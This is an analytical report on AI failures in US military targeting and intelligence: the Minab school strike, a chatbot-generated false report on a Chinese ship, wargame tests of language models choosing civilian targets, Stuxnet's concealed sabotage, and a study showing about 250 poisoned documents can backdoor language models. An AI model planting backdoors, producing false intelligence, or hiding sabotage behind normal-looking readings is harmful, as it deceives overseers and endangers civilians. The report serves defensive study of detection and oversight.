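Reviewers normally recheck planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Former military leaders told Albergotti that a reviewer who noticed something odd would usually ask for image-analysis software to compare old and new pictures. They did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. The software compared the pictures only after a person became suspicious, but some staff expected the software to flag anything suspicious first. Before the Black Hawk shootdown in 1994, people had likewise relied on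 safeguards that others were not providing.

Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional process in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the first day of a war would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it is unclear whether the command used this process. If it did use it, the officials would still have needed to look in the separate tool to find the 2019 remark.

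Checking the target against the no-strike list, which records protected sites, would probably not have helped. MIDB is the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, so the check would have compared one part of the database with another. If nobody had recorded the school in MIDB, it would have been missing from the no-strike list too.

Central Command's civilian-harm team was better placed to notice the school, because its work included mapping the civilian surroundings of targets and assessing who might be there. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. Politico had reported the same reduction by March, according to Air Force Times. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that only a few posts were restored during operations in Iran.

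Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials attributed this both to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning. Its review was not mandatory, though it had become routine. Even the full team would have had more than 100 first-day targets per person, so it would have had to choose which to examine closely. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab. But a simple map search might have been enough to raise them, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

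### The strike and the death toll

US and Israeli strikes began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The provincial governor said the missiles hit the school an hour later. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran.

Amnesty's later investigation, *USA/Iran*, found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact". These findings rule out stray missiles and narrow the search for a cause to the choice of target.

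Reported death tolls differ:

- Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).
- Amnesty International puts the toll at 168, including more than 100 children.
- Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives a figure of more than 165.
- Bloomberg reported nearly 200 deaths in June, about 120 of them children. In September it reported more than 150, including at least 123 children.
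- The US congressman Thomas Massie cited at least 156 deaths, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Iran's Mehr News Agency.

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The error had gone uncorrected for years, but it was easy to recognise after the strike because the harm was visible and the building was known to be a school. If the building had become a furniture warehouse, the strike would probably have counted as a success. Finding this one outdated entry is therefore weak evidence of how many others were out of date. Nobody has published a review of the other first-day targets.

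### Did AI cause the error?

According to all the leaked accounts, the database entry was wrong and planners believed it. No senior official has publicly confirmed this. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress on 19 May that the school was "located on an active" Revolutionary Guard cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Callous Disregard' of Hegseth, Top House Dem Does Not 'Trust' Pentagon* (2026). The base was next to the school, but his answer does not explain why the missiles hit a walled-off school building. Nothing in the leaked accounts suggests that planners knew about the school and attacked anyway, which would make the strike a deliberate decision rather than a data error.

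The United States could be legally responsible for the strike even if it made an honest mistake about the building. The UN mission found that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" and saw reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

The main dispute is about the role of AI. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. They described this as one of several failures, along with outdated intelligence, rushed planning and the cuts to civilian protection. Some headlines went further and blamed an "AI kill chain". *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that nothing published so far shows that an AI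 system independently decided to attack the school.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence points to its software as the cause. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise. Palantir can therefore be right about its obligations even if some users misunderstood what Maven did. Its denial also leaves open whether the software's design encouraged that misunderstanding, for example by showing old and recent entries in the same way.

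Albergotti's sources blame the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite images. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it could have compared the images or searched the internet. His article appeared on 18 March, early in the investigation, and several of his sources described how targeting usually works rather than what happened at Minab. His argument also shows only that software could have caught the error. Central Command already had access to image-analysis software and a language model, but these tools did not prevent the strike.

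The evidence strongly indicates that AI did not create the error. The site changed years before the war, an analyst's remark never reached the database, and later reviewers left the entry unchanged. No published account implicates AI in those failures.

It is much less clear whether Maven made the error harder to catch. Defense One argued in March that the platform lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. This is plausible and fits later reports that work was cut from hours to minutes. But earlier reviewers, who were not preparing the first day of a war, also missed the error. More time would have given the staff another chance to find it, but they might still have missed it.

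Overreliance on Maven is a known weakness at Central Command, but only a possible cause of this strike. The officials said that some staff expected Maven to flag old data. They did not say whether those people handled the Minab file or skipped a check because of this belief.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* objects to separating human error from AI at all, since the systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions. The staff's mistaken expectation of an automatic warning is a good example, since they held it only because they used Maven. But an investigator still needs to tell when the software made a difference, and one way is to ask what the same staff would have done without it. They would have started with the same wrong entry and given the Guard's navy the same priority. But they would have had more contact with each file and no reason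 to expect an automatic warning, and they might have approved fewer targets.

On present evidence, the strike seems to have resulted from an ordinary database error. People had several chances to correct it, though Maven may have removed one or two. Central Command's records could show how much that mattered. A log of who opened the Minab file, for how long, and which images they saw would be more useful than general statements about trust in AI. It would also help to know whether the screen showed the date of the database entry.

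### The new check in Maven

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. It looks for facts that would rule the target out and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

The source did not say how many anomalies the function found, how many were real errors or whether commanders removed any targets as a result, and nobody has published anything more precise. There is also no public figure for the errors it missed. An obvious first test would be to run the function on the February target list, with the Minab entry as it stood then, but no report mentions such a test.

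The function can only compare information it can access. In June, people familiar with the intelligence databases told Bloomberg that at least two systems used for remarks on imagery had historically not been connected to the targeting database, and that the resulting coordination problem continued. If the 2019 remark were still in such a system, the new function might not find it. It could still find the school by comparing satellite images or checking public maps. Some targeting experts favour such an automated check, with a person reviewing anything it flags, and the Pentagon began a similar AI project in June.

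If a warning leads staff to remove a site from the day's list but they leave its MIDB entry unchanged, the same wrong target could return in the next plan. Someone would have to be responsible for reporting each confirmed error to the people who maintain the database.

The function may also strengthen the habit that the investigators criticised, because staff now have some reason to expect Maven to flag old data. They may take the absence of a warning as evidence that a target is sound, much as the students in Skitka and colleagues' cockpit experiment did when their aid gave no warning. The function could catch many old entries but make staff less likely to find the ones it misses.

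### The unpublished investigation

Cooper ordered the investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to lead it. According to Lawfare, an unnamed official told NPR that the inquiry would establish "how this mistake happened", not whether it had happened. One of Bloomberg's sources said the general's team submitted its findings in April, but Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was still going on. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence review related to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

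In October, advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections in November at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg story, adds that officials had not chosen a date. Members of both parties in Congress have tried to force its release.

By early December 2026, after the elections, the Pentagon had apparently still not released the report. Two weeks after the elections, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) assessed the strike's legality in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, using the evidence available to outsiders. Officials have not said how much of the report they will make public, so even if it appears, it may not include the records needed to judge Maven's part in the error.

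## Language models in intelligence reports

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board it, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the incident public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

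At Minab, a database entry was out of date years before the war, but in the case of the Chinese ship, the AI itself apparently introduced the error. Chatbots run on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can summarise messages, draft reports and propose courses of action. A language model can make a glaring mistake about one ship, but it can also be slightly biased in one direction across thousands of documents, which is much harder to notice.

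### How a chatbot's answer became an intelligence report

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and used AI twice, according to Ynetnews's summary of CNN's story. The analyst first asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and produced a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated the report.

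Reformatting turned a chatbot's answer into the kind of document commanders were used to acting on. It probably also removed much of the answer's provenance, the record of where the information came from and what people or software did to it.

In an invented example, a ship's manifest lists vacuum pumps, and an intercepted message mentions a buyer who once dealt with a nuclear laboratory. An analyst asks a chatbot about the two together, and it answers that the shipment "may be consistent with" uranium enrichment. The chat window shows that a machine wrote the answer, and it includes the analyst's question and the word "may". The finished report has a reference number and states that the ship is carrying enrichment equipment. The pumps and the message are real, but the report's reader can no longer see that a chatbot connected them.

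Officers who receive a finished report normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Fluent writing can also mislead readers, because a language model can produce it whether or not the evidence supports the report. When a person doesn't understand the evidence, the report is often vague or disjointed, and a supervisor may notice.

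Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The description may fit the analyst, who could perhaps have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest, but it is a poorer fit for the officers who planned the boarding. They seem to have learned only during the late check that AI had helped write the report, so until then they were trusting what looked like a colleague's work. Training them to be sceptical of machines would not have helped if they didn't know a machine was involved.

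### What remains unknown

Every public account of the incident depends on CNN's unnamed sources, four of whom described the preparations. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for inspectors general to investigate this incident and the Minab strike, but their statement did not independently establish what happened.

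CNN could not find out which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists Pentagon deals with several AI companies, which doesn't narrow it down much. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the distinction may matter less than it seems.

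Accounts also differ on who combined the sources. Ynetnews and Hindustan Times say that the chatbot did, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst gave it both classified and public material. If the analyst supplied everything, they already had the evidence needed to check the answer, but if the chatbot retrieved the intercepts from a database, the analyst may never have read them.

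Nobody has said publicly what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't judge what kind of mistake this was. News reports call it a hallucination, the usual term for false information that a language model presents as fact. But the chatbot may instead have drawn a bad inference from genuine documents. The difference affects how to prevent a repeat, because a reviewer who looks up each cited source will find an invented fact but may miss a bad inference drawn from real sources.

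It is also unclear how officials found the error. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* says they went back to the original data and found inconsistencies. This is plausible, but it goes further than other accounts of CNN's story, and Keating writes that CNN's report does not explain the discovery. The military's chance of catching the next error would look different depending on whether this one was found through a required review, an officer's suspicion or a lucky phone call.

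### Why officials caught this error

The claim that the ship carried nuclear components was specific, and officials could check it against the underlying intelligence, which the government already had. They had a strong reason to check, because boarding a Chinese ship could have led to a clash between two nuclear powers. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". The cause was fairly easy to trace because officials had only one report by one analyst to examine.

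Even so, they checked very late. If the chatbot had made the same mistake about a ship that nobody planned to board, the ship might have gone onto a watch list and stayed there. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Some of those presumably led to less dramatic decisions, which would have received less scrutiny.

Experienced intelligence officials also told CNN that AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, several sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. In the experiments on faulty advice, however, experienced pilots also followed a false engine-fire message, which gives some reason to doubt that age is the main problem.

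A small bias would give officials much less to investigate. For example, a language model might summarise reports on 1,000 merchant ships a week. Careful analysts with the same material would label 50 of the ships suspicious, but the model would label 60 suspicious because it sometimes changes "unconfirmed" to "likely". The ten extra summaries would look no different from the rest. If the navy had recently switched to this model, a commander who saw the number rise from 50 to 60 might well conclude that smuggling had increased.

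A model that proposes courses of action could have a similar bias, for example by usually listing a strike before a blockade or leaving out the option to wait. Each list would still be reasonable, and the commander would still choose from it.

### Testing how language models choose targets

Researchers can look for such leanings by giving a model the same kind of decision many times. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute did this with simulated wars, testing OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

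In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. On each turn, every country could choose three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals, and dual-use targets such as power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use strike a casualty figure based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. He ran 30 simulations per model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, with only the region changed.

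| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | about 33% | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty figure per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty figure per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

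LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets almost four times as often as Gemini-2.5, the only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes. Such strikes were still rare for both models. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 actions, so civilian strikes were about 1.4 percent of LLaMA-3.1's actions and 0.4 percent of Gemini-2.5's. Someone who read only a few decisions from each model would probably see no civilian strikes and no difference between the two.

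Civilian strikes are nevertheless a poor example of gradual error, because an officer should notice a proposal to bomb a hospital. Dual-use strikes are a closer example, because a lawyer could defend many of them, depending on the military advantage and the expected harm. Every model chose about 15 or more per simulation. Drinkall describes earlier research that gave models unlawful orders and counted their refusals. Such tests would miss a tendency to choose dual-use targets too often. But his own test can't show that these models did so, because he had no human players to compare them with and the differences between the models were not statistically significant.

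The results on regional bias are also uncertain. The region made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes. Gemini-2.5 chose 1.82 times as many dual-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe. LLaMA-3.1 chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. GPT-4o showed a similar difference, but it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These differences might reflect a learned bias about each region, or a reasonable judgment that railways and bridges matter less in a conflict at sea. There is no agreed right answer to compare the choices with, so the results can't show which explanation is correct.

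Across all three models, the average casualty figure rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the simulations to 27.7 in the last five. A staff that planned with such a model over several weeks might gradually come to accept harsher options. But the crisis was also changing, and all six countries were reacting to one another, so human players might have escalated just as much.

Drinkall is cautious about what the test can predict. He notes that half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. He also notes that armed forces may use specially adapted versions of the models, although he considers it plausible that such tendencies would survive retraining for military use. He tested GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1, which came out in 2024, and Gemini-2.5, which came out in 2025. All three companies have since released newer models, so his figures don't show how current ones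 behave.

Chatbots showed a much stronger tendency in a more recent test. They almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons in a war game described in a King's College London preprint, which Euronews (2026) reported on in March. A tendency that strong is easy to find in a test, and a staff would be unlikely to overlook a nuclear threat in a draft plan. The result gives little indication of how often the same chatbots would make a small error in a routine summary.

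Because models differ, replacing one with another could change a command's plans even though no commander had changed the policy. Someone would have to compare the advice before and after the switch to notice, and it is uncertain whether anyone routinely does. GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different Pentagon AI project, and three did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

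### When many staffs use the same model

Intelligence officers trust a claim more when several reports support it, which makes sense if the reports could have been wrong for different reasons. But if three staffs give similar material to the same language model, they may all get the same wrong answer. An essay summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* warns that US agencies will probably rely on the same models, so many assessments could agree without independent evidence.

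The effect can be large even if the staffs share only some of their errors. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 ships carry banned parts. Three staffs each assess every ship, and each flags all 100 but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, or 495 ships. False alarms without a shared cause are independent. The table shows what happens when an officer acts only on ships that all three staffs have flagged.

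| Share of each staff's false alarms that come from a shared cause | Innocent ships flagged by all three | Chance that a ship flagged by all three carries banned parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 | 99% |
| One in ten | about 50 | 66% |
| Half | about 248 | 29% |
| All | 495 | 17% |

One staff's flag alone would be right 17 percent of the time, so in the last row the other two reports add nothing. The officer sees the same three reports in every row, so he can't tell from them how much weight their agreement deserves. He would need to know which model each staff used and what material it received, the kind of information that was lost when the analyst reformatted the report on the Chinese ship.

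A chatbot may also use an earlier machine-written report as a source if that report is in the database it searches. If a second staff then used the chatbot's output in its own report, it would seem to confirm the first staff's report, although both relied on the same original answer.

CNN's sources said that different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different tools under different rules. This makes quality harder to control, but it may reduce the number of errors the tools share. How much it helps depends on which models the tools use. Drinkall lists US defence contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and a military version of Meta's model, so many differently named products may run on a few models. Models from different companies may also share some errors because they learned from much of the same text.

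### Do people make the same shared errors?

Human analysts have leanings too. They attend the same schools, read one another's reports and use the same databases. According to US Central Command, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the same Navy jet for a missile in the 2003 Patriot case. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers" who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

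This is a fair reply to anyone who compares language models with a perfect analyst, but it doesn't show that human analysts are as likely as language models to share errors. People with the same evidence often disagree, and a commander can see from their disagreement that the evidence is weak. According to the essay summarised by HeadTopics, President Obama's advisers gave him different assessments of whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, although they had seen largely the same intelligence. If an AI system had merged their views into one figure, such as a 63.7 percent probability, he would not have seen how they differed. If several people all ask one model, they might never form different views.

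An experiment could measure how much sharing a language model leads staffs to make the same mistakes. Researchers would give 1,000 past cases with verified outcomes to three groups of staffs. Staffs in the first group would work without a language model, those in the second would all use the same model, and those in the third would each use a different one. The staffs would work separately, and the researchers would count how often two staffs in a group made the same mistake on the same case.

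Suppose two staffs assess the same 1,000 cases and each is wrong in 100. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about ten cases. If two staffs without a model were both wrong in 40 cases, and two staffs with the same model were both wrong in 80, agreement between the staffs with the model would be weaker evidence. But if the model cut each staff's errors from 100 to 50, and 40 of those were shared, the staffs with the model would share no more errors than the staffs without it and make fewer overall. The researchers would therefore need to report both how many errors each staff made and how many were shared. They should also record the direction of the errors, since a group that nearly always errs towards seeing a threat is more dangerous than its error rate suggests.

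The cases would have to be classified or more recent than the models' training data. Otherwise, that data might include their outcomes.

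## Deliberate corruption made to look like ordinary error

The Patriot's clock error and the outdated entry for the Minab school were accidents. An adversary who could reach a military's software or data might cause similar errors on purpose and leave the staff to blame ordinary faults. The best-documented sabotage of this kind is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in the late 2000s. Stuxnet interfered with industrial controls, not targeting, so the comparison is only partial.

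### Why an adversary might prefer small errors

Suppose that software recommends 100 targets a day and an adversary disables it. The staff notice within minutes, and engineers repair it in three days. The adversary has disrupted 300 recommendations and probably lost his access. If he instead raises the share of wrong targets from 5 to 8 percent, he corrupts only three more recommendations a day. But if nobody notices, the total reaches 300 after 100 days, and the staff may have used a munition on each wrong target.

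The staff could easily attribute the extra errors to innocent causes, such as more frequent enemy movement or tired analysts. Such explanations are usually right, so they help conceal deliberate corruption. Commanders who accept a wrong one may add to the damage, for example by replacing competent analysts.

An adversary won't always choose this approach. On the morning of an invasion, one hour without air defence could be worth more to him than a year of slightly worse target lists. Small errors also take a long time to add up, and he may be unable to tell whether they are having any effect.

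### How Stuxnet hid among ordinary breakdowns

The plant at Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines with fast-spinning rotors. Iran used an old design, the IR-1, which broke often. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put normal breakage at up to 10 percent a year, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a preliminary assessment by Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) for the Institute for Science and International Security.

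Iran coped with centrifuge failures by building new centrifuges faster than the old ones broke. The control-systems expert Ralph Langner explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Iran also built a protection system that cut off a failing centrifuge while the others kept running. Control-room screens showed each centrifuge that had been cut off as a grey dot. Grey dots were so normal that they appear in official press photographs from 2008, and a few more would not have alarmed anyone.

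The earlier of Stuxnet's two main versions raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, which put extra stress on the rotors. Before each attack it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop, so the operators and the alarm software received normal readings.

The later version, introduced in 2009, changed the rotors' speed for less than an hour about once a month. It suspended the plant's own control program, so any screen that took its figures from the controller would have kept showing the last normal speed. Because the rotors normally ran at a constant speed, an unchanging figure looked right. Langner found that this version did not replay old readings, although many accounts say it did.

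Langner argues that Stuxnet's creators kept the damage low on purpose. The earlier version monitored the centrifuges closely and seems designed to stop before it destroyed many at once. Iranian engineers would have traced hundreds of simultaneous failures to their cause fairly easily. Destroying that many would also have achieved little more, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges for the 4,000 it was operating. Langner adds that unexplained failures made the engineers doubt their own competence.

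He infers these intentions from the code, and they fit the earlier version better than the later one. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) concludes that the operators changed methods to destroy more centrifuges, and that the later damage was more noticeable. Langner agrees that the operators had become less worried about discovery, though he notes that the later version left the protection system running.

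### What Stuxnet destroyed and how it came to light

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. It had 8,692 installed at the peak, so normal breakage would account for at most about 220 in three months. Albright and colleagues considered whether a badly made batch was to blame, but that would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing. They also found two figures in Stuxnet's code that matched the IR-1 centrifuge. One was its normal speed, and the other was a maximum close to the speed at which its rotor would fly apart. But they could not confirm that Natanz used the type of motor control equipment that Stuxnet looked for.

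Production of enriched uranium rose during the same months. Anyone who followed only the plant's total output would have seen no sign of damage.

The Institute for Science and International Security later became more confident about Stuxnet's effect. Its February 2011 report, quoted by the newspaper Dawn, called the effect "significant" but said that the attack had not even delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. By October, the institute (2011) was stating without qualification that Stuxnet had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges. Langner still considered the outcome unclear in 2013, because no one had published how many controllers were infected. Stuxnet probably broke many of the 1,000, but outsiders can't tell which would have broken anyway.

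The evidence about the earlier version is weaker. Up to 20 percent of the centrifuges crashed when the plant began operating, and the institute calculated that this version could break about 18 percent of the centrifuges in each cascade (linked group) it attacked. But it attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a module, so one round at that rate would have broken about 6 percent of the module's centrifuges. The institute acknowledges that incompetent operation could also explain the crashes.

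Antivirus specialists found Stuxnet through its suspicious code, not through the centrifuges it broke. Somebody submitted a copy of the earlier version to a virus-checking website in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus firm, reported the later version on 17 June 2010, according to *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis by the security company Symantec (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011). That version copied itself between computers, exploited previously unknown flaws in Windows and carried stolen digital certificates, so it looked suspicious even to specialists who knew nothing about centrifuges. By late September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran.

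The way Stuxnet spread therefore exposed it, after its effects had failed to do so for at least a year. Langner thinks the earlier version might never have been discovered without the conspicuous later one.

### How far the comparison with targeting holds

Like the operators at Natanz, a targeting staff expects some failures, so a few more attract little attention. The staff also depends on the system itself for much of what it knows about the system's performance. In 1991, the Patriot computer likewise placed its search zone using the same faulty clock that had caused the error, and the crew saw nothing wrong.

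In one respect, an adversary would find errors easier to hide in targeting than in uranium enrichment. A staff may never learn what was in a warehouse it destroyed, whereas people can count broken centrifuges, and IAEA inspectors recorded their removal.

In another respect, targeting is harder to corrupt than the plant Stuxnet attacked. Stuxnet's creators knew the plant in great detail, and Langner notes that Iran's changes to the plant's layout would have made the earlier version of Stuxnet useless. A platform such as Maven draws on many changing sources, and people can reject its recommendations. An adversary could not easily predict or observe the effect of a small change on the final list of targets.

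An adversary may not need to touch the software. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes an exercise in which an AI system searched hotel surveillance video for a role-player. The man left through a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered, and the system gave that video a low priority. "Nothing had malfunctioned," writes Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist. He also cites accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew fire while the real forces moved freely. Such deception is much older than AI, but software that ranks what analysts see first gives an adversary a new reason to study what it ranks too low.

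### Corrupted training data

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of harmful training material. Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an adversary had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that would make it produce gibberish after a particular phrase and write normally otherwise.

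The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. Earlier research had assumed a share of 0.1 percent, which would have been roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

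In a different test, the researchers retrained finished models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of documents again mattered more than their share of the data, and adding a hundred times as much clean data made little difference.

These results have important limits. In a smaller experiment with another backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training would survive the safety training that commercial models later receive. The models they studied were small by 2026 standards, and Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

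A burst of gibberish is also close to the opposite of a gradual error, since any reader would notice it. An adversary who wanted a model to describe one country's ships as slightly more suspicious would probably have to outweigh all the genuine text about those ships, whereas an invented trigger phrase has no competing examples. The number of documents required might then grow with the training data after all. Souly and colleagues mention earlier work closer to a gradual error, in which 100 corrupted examples led a smaller model to treat chosen words and phrases as negative. However, those examples were used in a later stage of training, and data for that stage are usually harder for outsiders to reach than the public web.

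The study therefore weakens one reason to think large models are safe, but it does not show that anyone could give a military model a small, lasting bias.

### Has this happened to a military decision system?

Stuxnet is a confirmed case of hidden sabotage, but the system it sabotaged did not advise people on military decisions. Published accounts point to an outdated database in the Minab strike and a chatbot's mistake in the case of the Chinese ship, rather than to an adversary. Talbert's examples involve disguises and decoys, not corrupted training data.

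Even if such sabotage occurs, it may not become public. A military that discovered the sabotage would have good reasons to keep quiet, such as not revealing to the adversary what had worked.

### What defenders can do

Anthropic considers data poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the adversary has to choose his documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This advantage depends on the defender recognising the poisoning when he sees it. Antivirus companies, for example, had access to a copy of Stuxnet in 2007 but did not understand it for years.

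Protecting provenance records makes inspection easier. Engineers can store a digital fingerprint of each file, which will no longer match if someone changes the file. If they later distrust a source, they can find everything that came from it, remove it and retrain the model. They can also run the software without each source in turn. If dropping one small supplier of intercepts removes 30 warehouses from the target list, while dropping any similar supplier removes three or four, that supplier is worth investigating, though it might just be the best-informed one. A document with good provenance can still be false. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text.

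Independent sources help only if the same adversary can't easily corrupt them all. At Natanz, more screens would have been useless if they had taken their readings from the same controllers. Langner suggests that staff could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. In Talbert's exercise, a separate sensor suggested that the man had left the hotel. An analyst then rewound the video and recognised him by his uneven walk. A targeting staff could similarly check a sample of phone-based recommendations against imagery that the software had not processed.

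Outsiders can sometimes make such a comparison with simple figures. The Institute for Science and International Security divided Natanz's output by the number of centrifuges in use and found that this ratio fell sharply in late 2008 and early 2009, although the number of centrifuges had stayed fairly flat. The fall did not reveal the cause, but it would have justified a closer inspection.

Defenders can compare the current system with a trusted older version. Suppose a staff runs 1,000 warehouse files through both. The old version flags 200 and the new one flags 230. Their results differ on 60 files, 45 flagged only by the new version and 15 only by the old. Analysts can examine those 60 instead of all 1,000. If most of them come from one district or depend on one source, the analysts also know where to look for the cause.

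The older copy has to run on separate, clean computers. Stuxnet hid its changes from engineers who inspected an infected controller, but Langner notes that they could have removed it by reloading the legitimate program from a clean machine. The older copy becomes less accurate as the war changes, so some disagreements will reflect improvements in the newer version. If the adversary corrupted the system before someone made the copy, both versions will make the same mistake, which is a good reason to keep several copies from different dates. The comparison will also miss a backdoor unless the files include its trigger, so staff should use recent operational files as well as a standard test set.

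All these checks can also find accidental errors, such as unintended biases in language models, so a staff can use them without first proving sabotage. This matters because an adversary also gains if too much suspicion leads officers to abandon software that works. But sabotage, unlike accidental error, can be adapted to the tests. An adversary who learns which cases the staff use can make sure the system gets those right, so defenders should keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly.

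## How many checked decisions reveal a small shift

An adversary who raised the share of wrong targets from 5 to 8 percent would be hard to catch with spot checks. Among 20 decisions, a staff should expect one error at the old rate and one or two at the new rate, so 20 checks would be almost useless for detecting the change. They would need several hundred verified outcomes to tell the two rates apart, and several thousand if the rate had risen only to 6 percent. They would need just as many to detect an accidental increase of the same size.

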